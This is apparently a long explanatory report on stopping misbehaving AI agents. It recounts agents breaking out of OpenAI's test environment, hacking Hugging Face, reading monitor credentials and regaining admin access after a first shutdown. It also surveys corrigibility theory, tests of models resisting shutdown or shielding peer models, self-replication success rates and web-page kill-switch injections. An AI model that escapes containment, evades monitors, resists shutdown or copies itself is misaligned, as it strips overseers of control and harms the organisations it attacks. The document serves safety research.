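Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew about it. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as summarized in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents' first recovered action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, and they entered the company's main systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, after 17,613 recorded actions.

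The agents kept running, and from 13 to 19 July they targeted OpenAI's internal networks. A company under attack can block access to its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop these agents, and it didn't yet know that it needed to.

### The second attempt

On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs more than five hours later.

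| Time (UTC) | Time since alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | – | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents have access to 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their container |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55, 20 July | 12 h 52 min | Responders delete that administrator account |

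OpenAI's later 30-minute rule would have required a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that these secrets included sensor credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used the credentials to interfere with the tool, but an operator whose agents have read such credentials has less reason to trust its monitoring when it checks whether the agents have stopped.

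Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model from the two that had broken into Hugging Face. They regained administrator access to Artifactory using signing-key material and code that earlier activity had left where any user of the store could read it. The key was probably one that agents had stolen on 13 July without OpenAI noticing. Ending every process of the original two models would not have prevented this intrusion.

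In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six Pods that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that served as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. Staff first blocked all outbound network access from the research containers, and later removed Artifactory from that environment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI also shut down the container service it used for training.

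This time staff went well beyond the package store. They wiped the machines they knew agents had compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. The wider cleanup was justified because, starting on 9 July, agents had replaced a trusted program in the store with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it, but an ordinary container restart could have run it, even with every agent stopped.

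The agents had also stored credentials and tools in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Staff arranged to preserve these files before removing them. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. That helped the companies establish that they were probably investigating the same incident. If staff had deleted the files without preserving them first, they might have taken longer to discover the break-in.

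### Finding the rest of the model family

By 20 July, OpenAI had stopped one evaluation, but other jobs could still use the same models. OpenAI took another nine days to deal with those jobs.

| Date | Step | Nothing is executing | Nobody can restart it without authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | ExploitGym blocked | No: other work with the models continues | No reported lock on the weights |
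| 23 July | Reports that all the family's workloads have shut down; weights locked | No: at least one checkpoint missed | Partly |
| 25 July | Training and inference of the main model and its derivatives stopped | No: the same checkpoint is still missing from the list | Partly |
| 29 July | Missed checkpoint found and shut down | Apparently yes | Partly: nobody outside can confirm that every copy is locked |

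The entries for 23 and 25 July are hard to reconcile. If every workload in the family had shut down by 23 July, OpenAI should have had no training or inference left to stop two days later. The first report may have been wrong, or it may have used a narrower definition of a workload. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

It describes the checkpoint found on 29 July as "low-traffic". A search for busy machines could easily miss a copy that handles few requests, but a complete register of checkpoints would include it. OpenAI has not said how staff found this one, who was using it, or what it did during the six days after the reports of a complete shutdown. Nothing suggests that the checkpoint hid itself. This is the same kind of gap as the wholesaler's forgotten "stock-helper", except that OpenAI kept looking after its first reports of success.

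OpenAI also doesn't make clear which related models it shut down. It stopped derivatives of the main research model, which a good inventory would include. But the model whose agents used the leftover key belonged to the same family as Astra, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it shut that model down too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the Hugging Face intrusion, remained available to customers. OpenAI had run Sol with reduced safeguards in the evaluation, so it could reasonably stop that use without withdrawing the product. Still, an outsider who heard that OpenAI had "shut down the models" could wrongly assume that Sol was one of them.

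OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them, which means encrypting them under new keys so that the old keys no longer work. These steps make an unauthorized restart much harder, but only from copies that staff found. The technical report gives no completion date for the rekeying.

The third test, that nothing restarts by itself, is easier to judge for ExploitGym than for other jobs. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from launching and required separate clearance before other work with the models could resume. It has not described what it did about queued training jobs or programs that restart failed jobs.

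It is even harder to establish that no earlier instruction was still taking effect, because the agents had acted on other organizations' systems. OpenAI later reviewed its agents' wider activity and by late October had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Those notices cover more than the July incident, but they show how long it can take to find what agents have left elsewhere.

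### OpenAI's planned changes

OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as of security, so its plan covers the models' training as well as the systems around them.

The most useful addition for shutdown is a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the whole company by job type, agent type or task. In July, staff could have used it to stop every ExploitGym run with one order. It might not have caught the checkpoint found on 29 July, because finding that checkpoint required searching for every version of a model, including versions outside an evaluation. OpenAI's later Control Room has a similar limit, because someone still has to know which jobs to mark as stopped.

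OpenAI also plans to decide in advance who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system and approve its return. It will escalate certain behaviour, such as agents coordinating across separate runs without permission or trying to get around a boundary. Both had occurred by late May. If the rules had existed then, senior responders would probably have heard about the sighting of the message board well before they had to decide about restarting the evaluations on 7 July.

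The network changes address how agents regained access after the first shutdown. OpenAI will run untrusted code in virtual machines, with one set of network restrictions around each machine and a separate set around the cluster. Neither the code nor a compromised service should be able to change those restrictions. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing shared services such as Artifactory, because a container without a direct internet connection could still reach the internet through a connected server.

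Overlapping barriers help only if no single flaw can defeat them all, as with the five keyholders' security devices. The agents had access to the monitoring tool's credentials, which is a reason to keep the tool's controls away from the systems it monitors.

In training, OpenAI is using more graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely. This could remove some of the pressure that led to the message board, although a model still has to recognize that a task is impossible. OpenAI says it eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. In July, an automatic stop could have saved hours on the day of the second alarm. It would not have responded to the late-May warning unless someone had already defined that behaviour as severe.

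### What outsiders cannot confirm

Nearly everything public about the two shutdowns comes from OpenAI. The company gave two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, access to internal records, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins after staff had rebuilt Artifactory and ends six days before the second alarm, so it includes neither response. Their 91-page review focuses on how the agents worked together. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but as an adviser rather than an independent investigator.

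Hugging Face's account is independent, but it covers only Hugging Face's side of the break-in. Willison (2026) called the company's technical timeline of 28 July extremely detailed and noted that OpenAI had yet to explain how its agents escaped. Forlini (2026) made a similar comparison the next day in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI's full report followed four weeks later.

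The two companies' timelines agree on the main dates but may differ on when the agents first ran a command with full privileges on an outside test machine. In Dubach's summary, Hugging Face puts this at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed entry for such a command is at 11:34, more than seven hours later, though the two may not refer to the same machine. The gap could reflect different logs, and it doesn't affect the shutdown, but it is a reason not to assume that a timeline is complete because it gives times to the minute.

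The number of affected organizations was also unclear for some time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the agents had hacked four services besides Hugging Face and that OpenAI had not named the four. OpenAI's later report named the cloud company Modal, where the agents had taken over a customer's application, but did not name Organization 1. It said that in both cases the agents had compromised a customer's account or application, not the company's own platform.

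Outside scrutiny became a more sensitive question after OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, which he described as part of his work. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had violated its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company has not published details that would let an outsider decide who is right. In these accounts, none of the three claims that the technical report misstates the shutdown.

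### The wider pauses and their end

After the July incident, OpenAI also paused work by models that had not taken part in it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. The company then reviewed jobs individually before letting them resume. Separately, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later stressed that this had not stopped all research.

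On 20 September, OpenAI began a second, broader pause, which covered training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, but it happened two months after the July shutdown, while the company was still tightening its networks.

OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, after changes to its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the company's new approach as building "an offline world" for the models.

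OpenAI was more careful about this restart than about the one on 7 July. It first had teams of agents attack the new environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers that should have kept them apart. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before training resumed. It also says the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists.

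METR and Redwood Research published further findings on 22 October, from a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

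## Models that act against their own shutdown

Many agents receive a stop order as text and can respond to it. An agent that works against the order makes every other step of a shutdown harder.

An agent can resist shutdown without fearing death. Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent picks whatever action gives it the highest expected score. It scores 10 if it finishes the day's orders and 3 if staff shut it down and take over. There is a 50% chance that they will do so this afternoon. If the agent does nothing about the shutdown, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. If it could cut the chance of a shutdown to 10%, its expected score would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3. Nobody gave it the goal of staying on, but staying on helps it finish the orders, as it would help with most other tasks. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*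 stresses that such results require only ordinary maximizing of expected scores.

The argument that an agent will resist shutdown because staying on helps it reach its goals is weaker than it looks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that an agent may also have other goals, such as respecting what people want, and that these can outweigh the benefit of staying on. Thorstad also criticizes a 2023 theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any of the scoring rules that do best in training. Under that assumption, an agent in a new situation will usually avoid shutdown, because there are many ways to carry on and only one way to stop. Thorstad objects that trained models carry lessons over to new cases. For example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

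Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though it would ordinarily have reasons to resist them. The system must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes. An agent that always stops when told but ignores a broken stop button is therefore not fully corrigible.

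### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that a robot can have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is trying to do what is good for a human but isn't sure what that is. In their model, the robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the AI's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the action is good or bad, she allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

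Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever case it is. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At an error rate of 10%, deferring to the human is worth 5 to the robot. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting without her, and at 50% the robot does better by bypassing her.

The robot's confidence matters just as much. If the robot believes the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, and the human errs with probability e, deferring beats acting by 10 × (1 − p − e). The robot should therefore defer only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. If the robot is certain, it gains nothing by asking a perfect human and does worse by asking one who makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a more general result, that when the human makes mistakes, the robot will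 keep its off-switch only if it is uncertain, although uncertainty alone may not be enough.

Overconfidence is therefore dangerous. Suppose the robot believes the action is 99% likely to be good when the true figure is 60%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot acts without asking, which has a true expected value of 2, when deferring to the human would have had an expected value of 5.5.

An AI system can also have a good reason to bypass a human who always makes the best decision she can with the information she has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants her AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the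 new. Running new code is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old, where it crashes the computer. Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, she can decide only by her operating system, and the average result is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, she can tell which code it has when it asks, and the average rises to 1.75. The best plan therefore has the assistant act without permission half the time, even though it shares her goal completely.

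The game's main weakness as a guide to real systems is its assumption that the robot is trying to serve the human. If a system has a different goal, the human's better knowledge of her own interests gives it no reason to defer to her.

### Utility indifference

Another approach is to adjust the agent's score so that a shutdown does not lower it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard ready to set off a detonator and destroy an AI if it turns against people. The AI has a reason to take control of the guard or the detonator unless it is indifferent to the explosion.

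The designers could give the purchasing agent 7 extra points whenever staff shut it down, so that it scores 10 for a shutdown, the same as for finishing.

| What the agent does | Chance of shutdown | Expected score | Expected score with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a shutdown less likely | 10% | 9.3 | 10 |
| Leaves matters alone | 50% | 6.5 | 10 |
| Makes a shutdown more likely | 90% | 3.7 | 10 |

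With the correction, the agent has no reason to try to change the chance of a shutdown. A bonus of 8 would give it a reason to provoke one.

The main objection is that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the switch working either. If repairing a broken stop button lowered the agent's score by 0.1 points, it would leave the button broken. Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires an AI that can modify itself to want the switch to survive, which the correction does not ensure. Soares and colleagues wanted shutdown behaviour to carry over to any new subsystems an agent creates. The abstract of *Corrigibility* says nobody had shown that any proposal met all the requirements, and calls the problem "wide-open".

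*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, as in the safety valves described earlier. An AI that learned to escape control would then switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein considers this a less serious problem.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley set out three requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the button being pressed, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proved that these requirements are hard to combine. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button is not pressed will reliably try to stop it being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference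 will press the button itself. The assumptions include that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead and does not object to tampering with the button in itself.

Thorstad objects that the proof leaves out the human's request, which is evidence that carrying on may be harmful. If the purchasing agent concludes from the request that there is a 10% chance of a disaster worth −100, carrying on is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, which is less than the 3 points for stopping. This works only if the agent's score includes the disaster. Thornley's defenders could deny that it does, but Thorstad holds that they need to argue for that.

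Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths, so that they have no reason to prolong their operation. Cullen and colleagues tested this in 2026 with agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. They rewarded agents for choosing short and long games equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible in each. The agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

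An agent that is neutral about how long it runs loses some performance. Suppose the purchasing agent can safely place 10 orders today, or 50 if it asks staff to let it run all week. An ordinary agent asks for the week. A perfectly neutral one picks each length half the time and averages 30 orders. If the longer run allowed 1,000 orders, the neutral agent would average 505. It would still get a perfect score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare each run only with the best run of the same length.

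### What this means for many instances

All three models concern one agent and one switch. Suppose the wholesaler runs six instances and staff decide to stop instance A. A might accept this but still prevent staff from stopping instance B, or start a successor.

In the off-switch game, the agent A lets its overseer decide on any action it asks about. This includes starting a successor, which A should ask about if it is unsure whether staff would approve. But an overseer gets more questions when more instances are running. If her error rate rises from 5% to 45% because six agents consult her instead of one, the value of deferring falls from 5.5 to 1.5, and each agent does better by acting without consulting her.

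Utility indifference removes a system's incentive to interfere only with the shutdown switch that its designers corrected for. If system A is scored on all the day's orders and system B handles some of them, A loses points when staff stop B, so it has a reason to protect B. Correcting for A's own shutdown also gives A no reason to avoid leaving a successor behind.

Thornley's approach depends on how the designers define the length of a future. If length means A's own running time, A may still prefer a future in which B survives to one of the same length in which B does not, and so resist B's shutdown. If length means the time until the last instance stops, stopping A alone does not change the length, so A may prefer to stay on and resist its own shutdown.

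*Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only when its subagents have shut down too. That is the right definition for an operator, but it still has to be built into training, which has to include cases where the agent could keep another agent running.

### Experiments on single models

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. In the version published in 2026, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

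The models' resistance to shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. With an instruction to comply with shutdown in the user's prompt, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt made clear that the shutdown came before the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when an instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

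In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check the request's digital signature first. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance. The main experiment had 3,000 tests for each model on each of three sets of software tasks, or 63,000 in total. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests built on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% of those built on Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% of those built on SWE-chat, which consists of real developers' sessions.

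The researchers also ran 300 tests per model on Terminal-Bench with no signature to check. They planted 32 unauthorized requests per model in files and query results, and stopping was the wrong response to these.

| Model | Did not stop, Terminal-Bench | Did not stop, real sessions | Did not stop, Terminal-Bench without signatures | Stopped by planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
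| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that obeyed genuine requests most often tended to be the easiest for an impostor to stop. Signed orders therefore help with models as well as with nodes, but they do not solve the whole problem. In the real sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. Some of these were probably mistakes in selecting an option, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in those sessions the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

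Even a low rate of continuing after a shutdown instruction can be too high for a fleet. If each of 200 agents independently has a 0.3% chance of carrying on, the chance that all of them stop is 0.997²⁰⁰, or 55%. An operator who relies on the agents' cooperation would leave at least one running about 45% of the time.

Another limitation, which Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, is that the test measures only what a model does after a shutdown request arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

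### System cards and models that protect other models

Developers report their own safety tests of a model in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties compared with Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This assessment covers the model as a whole and doesn't predict how often a model will carry on after an unsigned request, as Fable 5 did in 23% of the Terminal-Bench tests.

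OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models tried to get around restrictions, a behavior related to resisting shutdown. When a second model had blocked a command as unsafe, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra did so in none. When the barrier was a warning or a denial of access, the rates were 64% for Sol and 19% for Astra. A refused command and a stop order both prevent the agent from finishing, but an agent that accepts one may not accept the other.

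The card also reports a test of contact between agents, in which OpenAI gave the models a browsing task with a simulated message board that urged agents to misbehave. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. An instance that follows such instructions might accept its own shutdown but still help another agent avoid being shut down.

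Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes recent findings that frontier models protected other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. The main study, by Potter and colleagues in March 2026, put models under pressure in situations built around a fellow model. It therefore shows that such behaviour can occur, but gives little idea of how often it would in ordinary work. The large test by Biyani and colleagues does not help estimate that frequency, because it covers only each model's own shutdown.

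### Why models carry on

The best-supported explanation for why models act against their own shutdown is that they are trying to finish the task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven kinds of office and computing work, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. Some shortcuts interfered with shutdown controls, and others took resources such as another team's budget. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

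The researchers changed one condition at a time. When they blocked the approved procedure, the number of shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. When the shortcut was allowed but no longer helped with the task, its use fell by 7.6 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. This pattern fits an agent trying to complete its task, as does the way OpenAI's July agents kept returning to the problems they couldn't solve.

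Ambiguous instructions explain part of the Palisade results. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same setting and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The model stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. But ambiguity cannot easily explain why Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time after a similar clarification, or why models kept working after verifying a signed order to stop.

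Doubt about who sent the order was the most common reason models gave for not complying on Terminal-Bench. It appeared in 38.6% of the non-compliant responses, mostly from Qwen, although few of those responses used the signature check. Other models gave reasons to do with the task. After Kimi was warned that its budget was nearly used up and ordered to stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Such statements are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, and more than half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason.

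There is less evidence that models value their own survival. According to Thorstad, when the DeepMind researchers also told three leading models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, the models stopped resisting. A model that valued its survival should have resisted more. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues likewise found no increase in resistance when they added an existential threat. However, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that more training on human feedback made models express a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. It also cautions that choosing to keep running in a test does not demonstrate a self-preservation motive. These results don't rule out such a motive in future models, because the large tests cover only goals supplied in the prompt, not those a model might acquire in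 training.

Some results may also depend on an artificial setting. In one widely reported experiment, Claude 4 tried to coerce a fictional supervisor into cancelling its shutdown, but the emails it had read fitted together as neatly as a story's plot. A model may treat such a scene as a role to play, or recognize it as a test. An artificial setting can't explain every result, though. Qwen failed to stop in 6.1% of the real developer sessions in *ShutdownMod*, and AI judges rated those sessions, even with the shutdown request added, about as test-like as genuine records of use. A model that recognizes a test might also behave better than usual, in which case the measured failure rates are too low.

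The reason an agent carries on affects which remedy is likely to work. If it carries on to finish its task, giving it an acceptable way to leave work unfinished should help. In a small follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved procedure was blocked. A reminder of the policy, a clear limit in the prompt, or an approved way to report the obstacle each reduced this to 4 of 18. Because the models still took the shortcut in 22% of runs, an operator would also need a way to cut the agent off from outside the model.

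## Stopping copies the operator does not control

To cut off an agent without relying on the model's own behavior, an operator must control something the agent needs, such as its node, its credentials or its link to the model. The operator may control none of these when a copy of the weights runs on somebody else's hardware.

### Why nobody can recall the weights

The publisher of a downloadable model usually has no list of the people who hold copies, and the weights run without contacting the publisher. Taking down the download page stops new downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies. If 10,000 people have the file and 99% delete it on request, 100 copies remain, and anyone who holds one can publish it again.

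People also modify published weights and release the results under new names. Lee and colleagues, for example, tested a version of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 from which someone had removed the safety training. It was the most popular such version on Hugging Face. A publisher that asked people to delete the original would also have to find versions like this one.

Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, but at first fewer people have them. If the thief took only an encrypted file, the operator can keep the key from the thief. If the file was readable, the operator has to find every copy before the thief passes it on, which may happen within days or minutes. A government order to the developer doesn't help in either case.

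### Tracing a copy and cutting it off

Someone still has to find the hardware and persuade whoever controls it to act. Suppose the contractor with the leftover credential copies the wholesaler's purchasing agent to two rented servers and a computer at home. The copy on one server starts ordering goods in the wholesaler's name, and a supplier complains.

The supplier's log records the internet address that sent the orders, and public registers list the hosting company that holds it. The hosting company finds the customer's account and sees a second server on it. It saves both disks as evidence and suspends the account. The payment details identify the contractor, and investigators with a court order can search the home computer. If the contractor had used only the home computer, and it had contacted nobody, investigators would have had no address to trace.

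Revoking accounts can stop a copy before anyone finds its hardware, because a copy needs an account with some company to rent a server, receive money or hire a person. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance platforms, and publicity campaigns that urge people not to cooperate with rogue systems. The identity checks burden honest customers, and they fail if a human accomplice opens the account. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, a Romanian news report, points out that a system running on hijacked machines doesn't have to pay for them.

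Repairing security flaws in possible targets works even if nobody knows where the copies are. Barnett and colleagues recommend searching for such flaws widely and in advance. They also want fail-safes in power grids, supply chains and stock markets, so that an AI system can't set off a chain of failures. They say that finding the copies could be "very difficult or effectively impossible" if many run on consumer hardware.

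### How often models succeed in copying themselves

The best measurements come from Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told agents to break into a second server and start a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The researchers excluded runs in which the model refused, and counting those as failures lowers some of the success rates considerably.

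| Model | Successes, refusals left out | Rate | Rate with refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

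The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B because they could not copy their own weights, which stay with their developers. The three Qwen models copied themselves, and the smallest, which needs only one data-centre chip, did best.

Copies could also make further copies. A successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B produced a second-generation copy in 9% of runs, and third-generation attempts succeeded in 6%. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B began on a rented machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The researchers then ended the test.

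A low success rate is less reassuring if an agent can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each has a 19% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 88% (1 − 0.81¹⁰). If each has a 6% chance, it is 46%.

These rates are still weak evidence of what would happen on the open internet. The researchers told the agents to copy themselves, so the test doesn't show whether a model would do this unprompted. Each target had a single flaw that was easy to exploit, and no further defences. The researchers also supplied suitable chips, and nobody was trying to stop the agents. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals using agents than about AI spreading by itself.

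RepliBench, an older test from UK AISI, measures the separate skills that replication requires. A model that fails them probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all may still be unable to combine them. According to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of TechCrunch reporting, the models tested struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorized copying may be more likely inside an AI company, where the servers and software for running large models are already in place. The operator can reach such copies if its inventory includes them.

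In October 2026, Anthropic reported self-replication tests on household devices such as cheap television boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security barriers removed, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Anthropic projected that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. It had not shown an AI system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

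Two of the largest developers no longer use these measurements to decide whether to release a model. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a release.

### Asking the agent to stop

The owner of a website under attack can control what the attacking agent reads there, even without access to the agent's machine. Lee and colleagues define an external AI kill switch as a way to halt a malicious agent's task using only signals in the agent's environment, such as text on a web page. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, appeared in November 2025, and a 2026 revision covers newer models.

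The benchmark has 550 harmful prompts in eight categories, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. The researchers place a message on the second page the agent visits and record whether it halts at once, halts later or carries on to the end. The message always reaches the agent, so the results are an upper limit on what a website could achieve. A real agent might skip the page or fail to load the part containing the message.

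Lee and colleagues tried four kinds of message. A direct command to stop halted agents at once in 46.3% of cases on average, a legal warning in 22.6%, and a string of characters optimized by computer in 3.7%. The best was a text that the researchers had selected by trying many candidates on other models, with 47.1%. Its results by model, leaving out agents that refused the task before they saw the message, were:

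| Model | Ordinary agent | Agent told in advance to ignore such messages | Agent that also processes images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 74% | 32% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 19% | 91% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 48% | 13% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 1% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 without safety training | 39% | not tested | not tested |

The middle column matters most against a determined attacker, because whoever launches the agent also writes its instructions. One added instruction cut the average success rate for these four models from 57% to 16%.

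The method also depends on the model obeying instructions on a stranger's web page. Developers are trying to remove this weakness because criminals can use it to hijack the model. Training the model to ignore such instructions makes it safer for its user, but also makes it harder for a website to stop.

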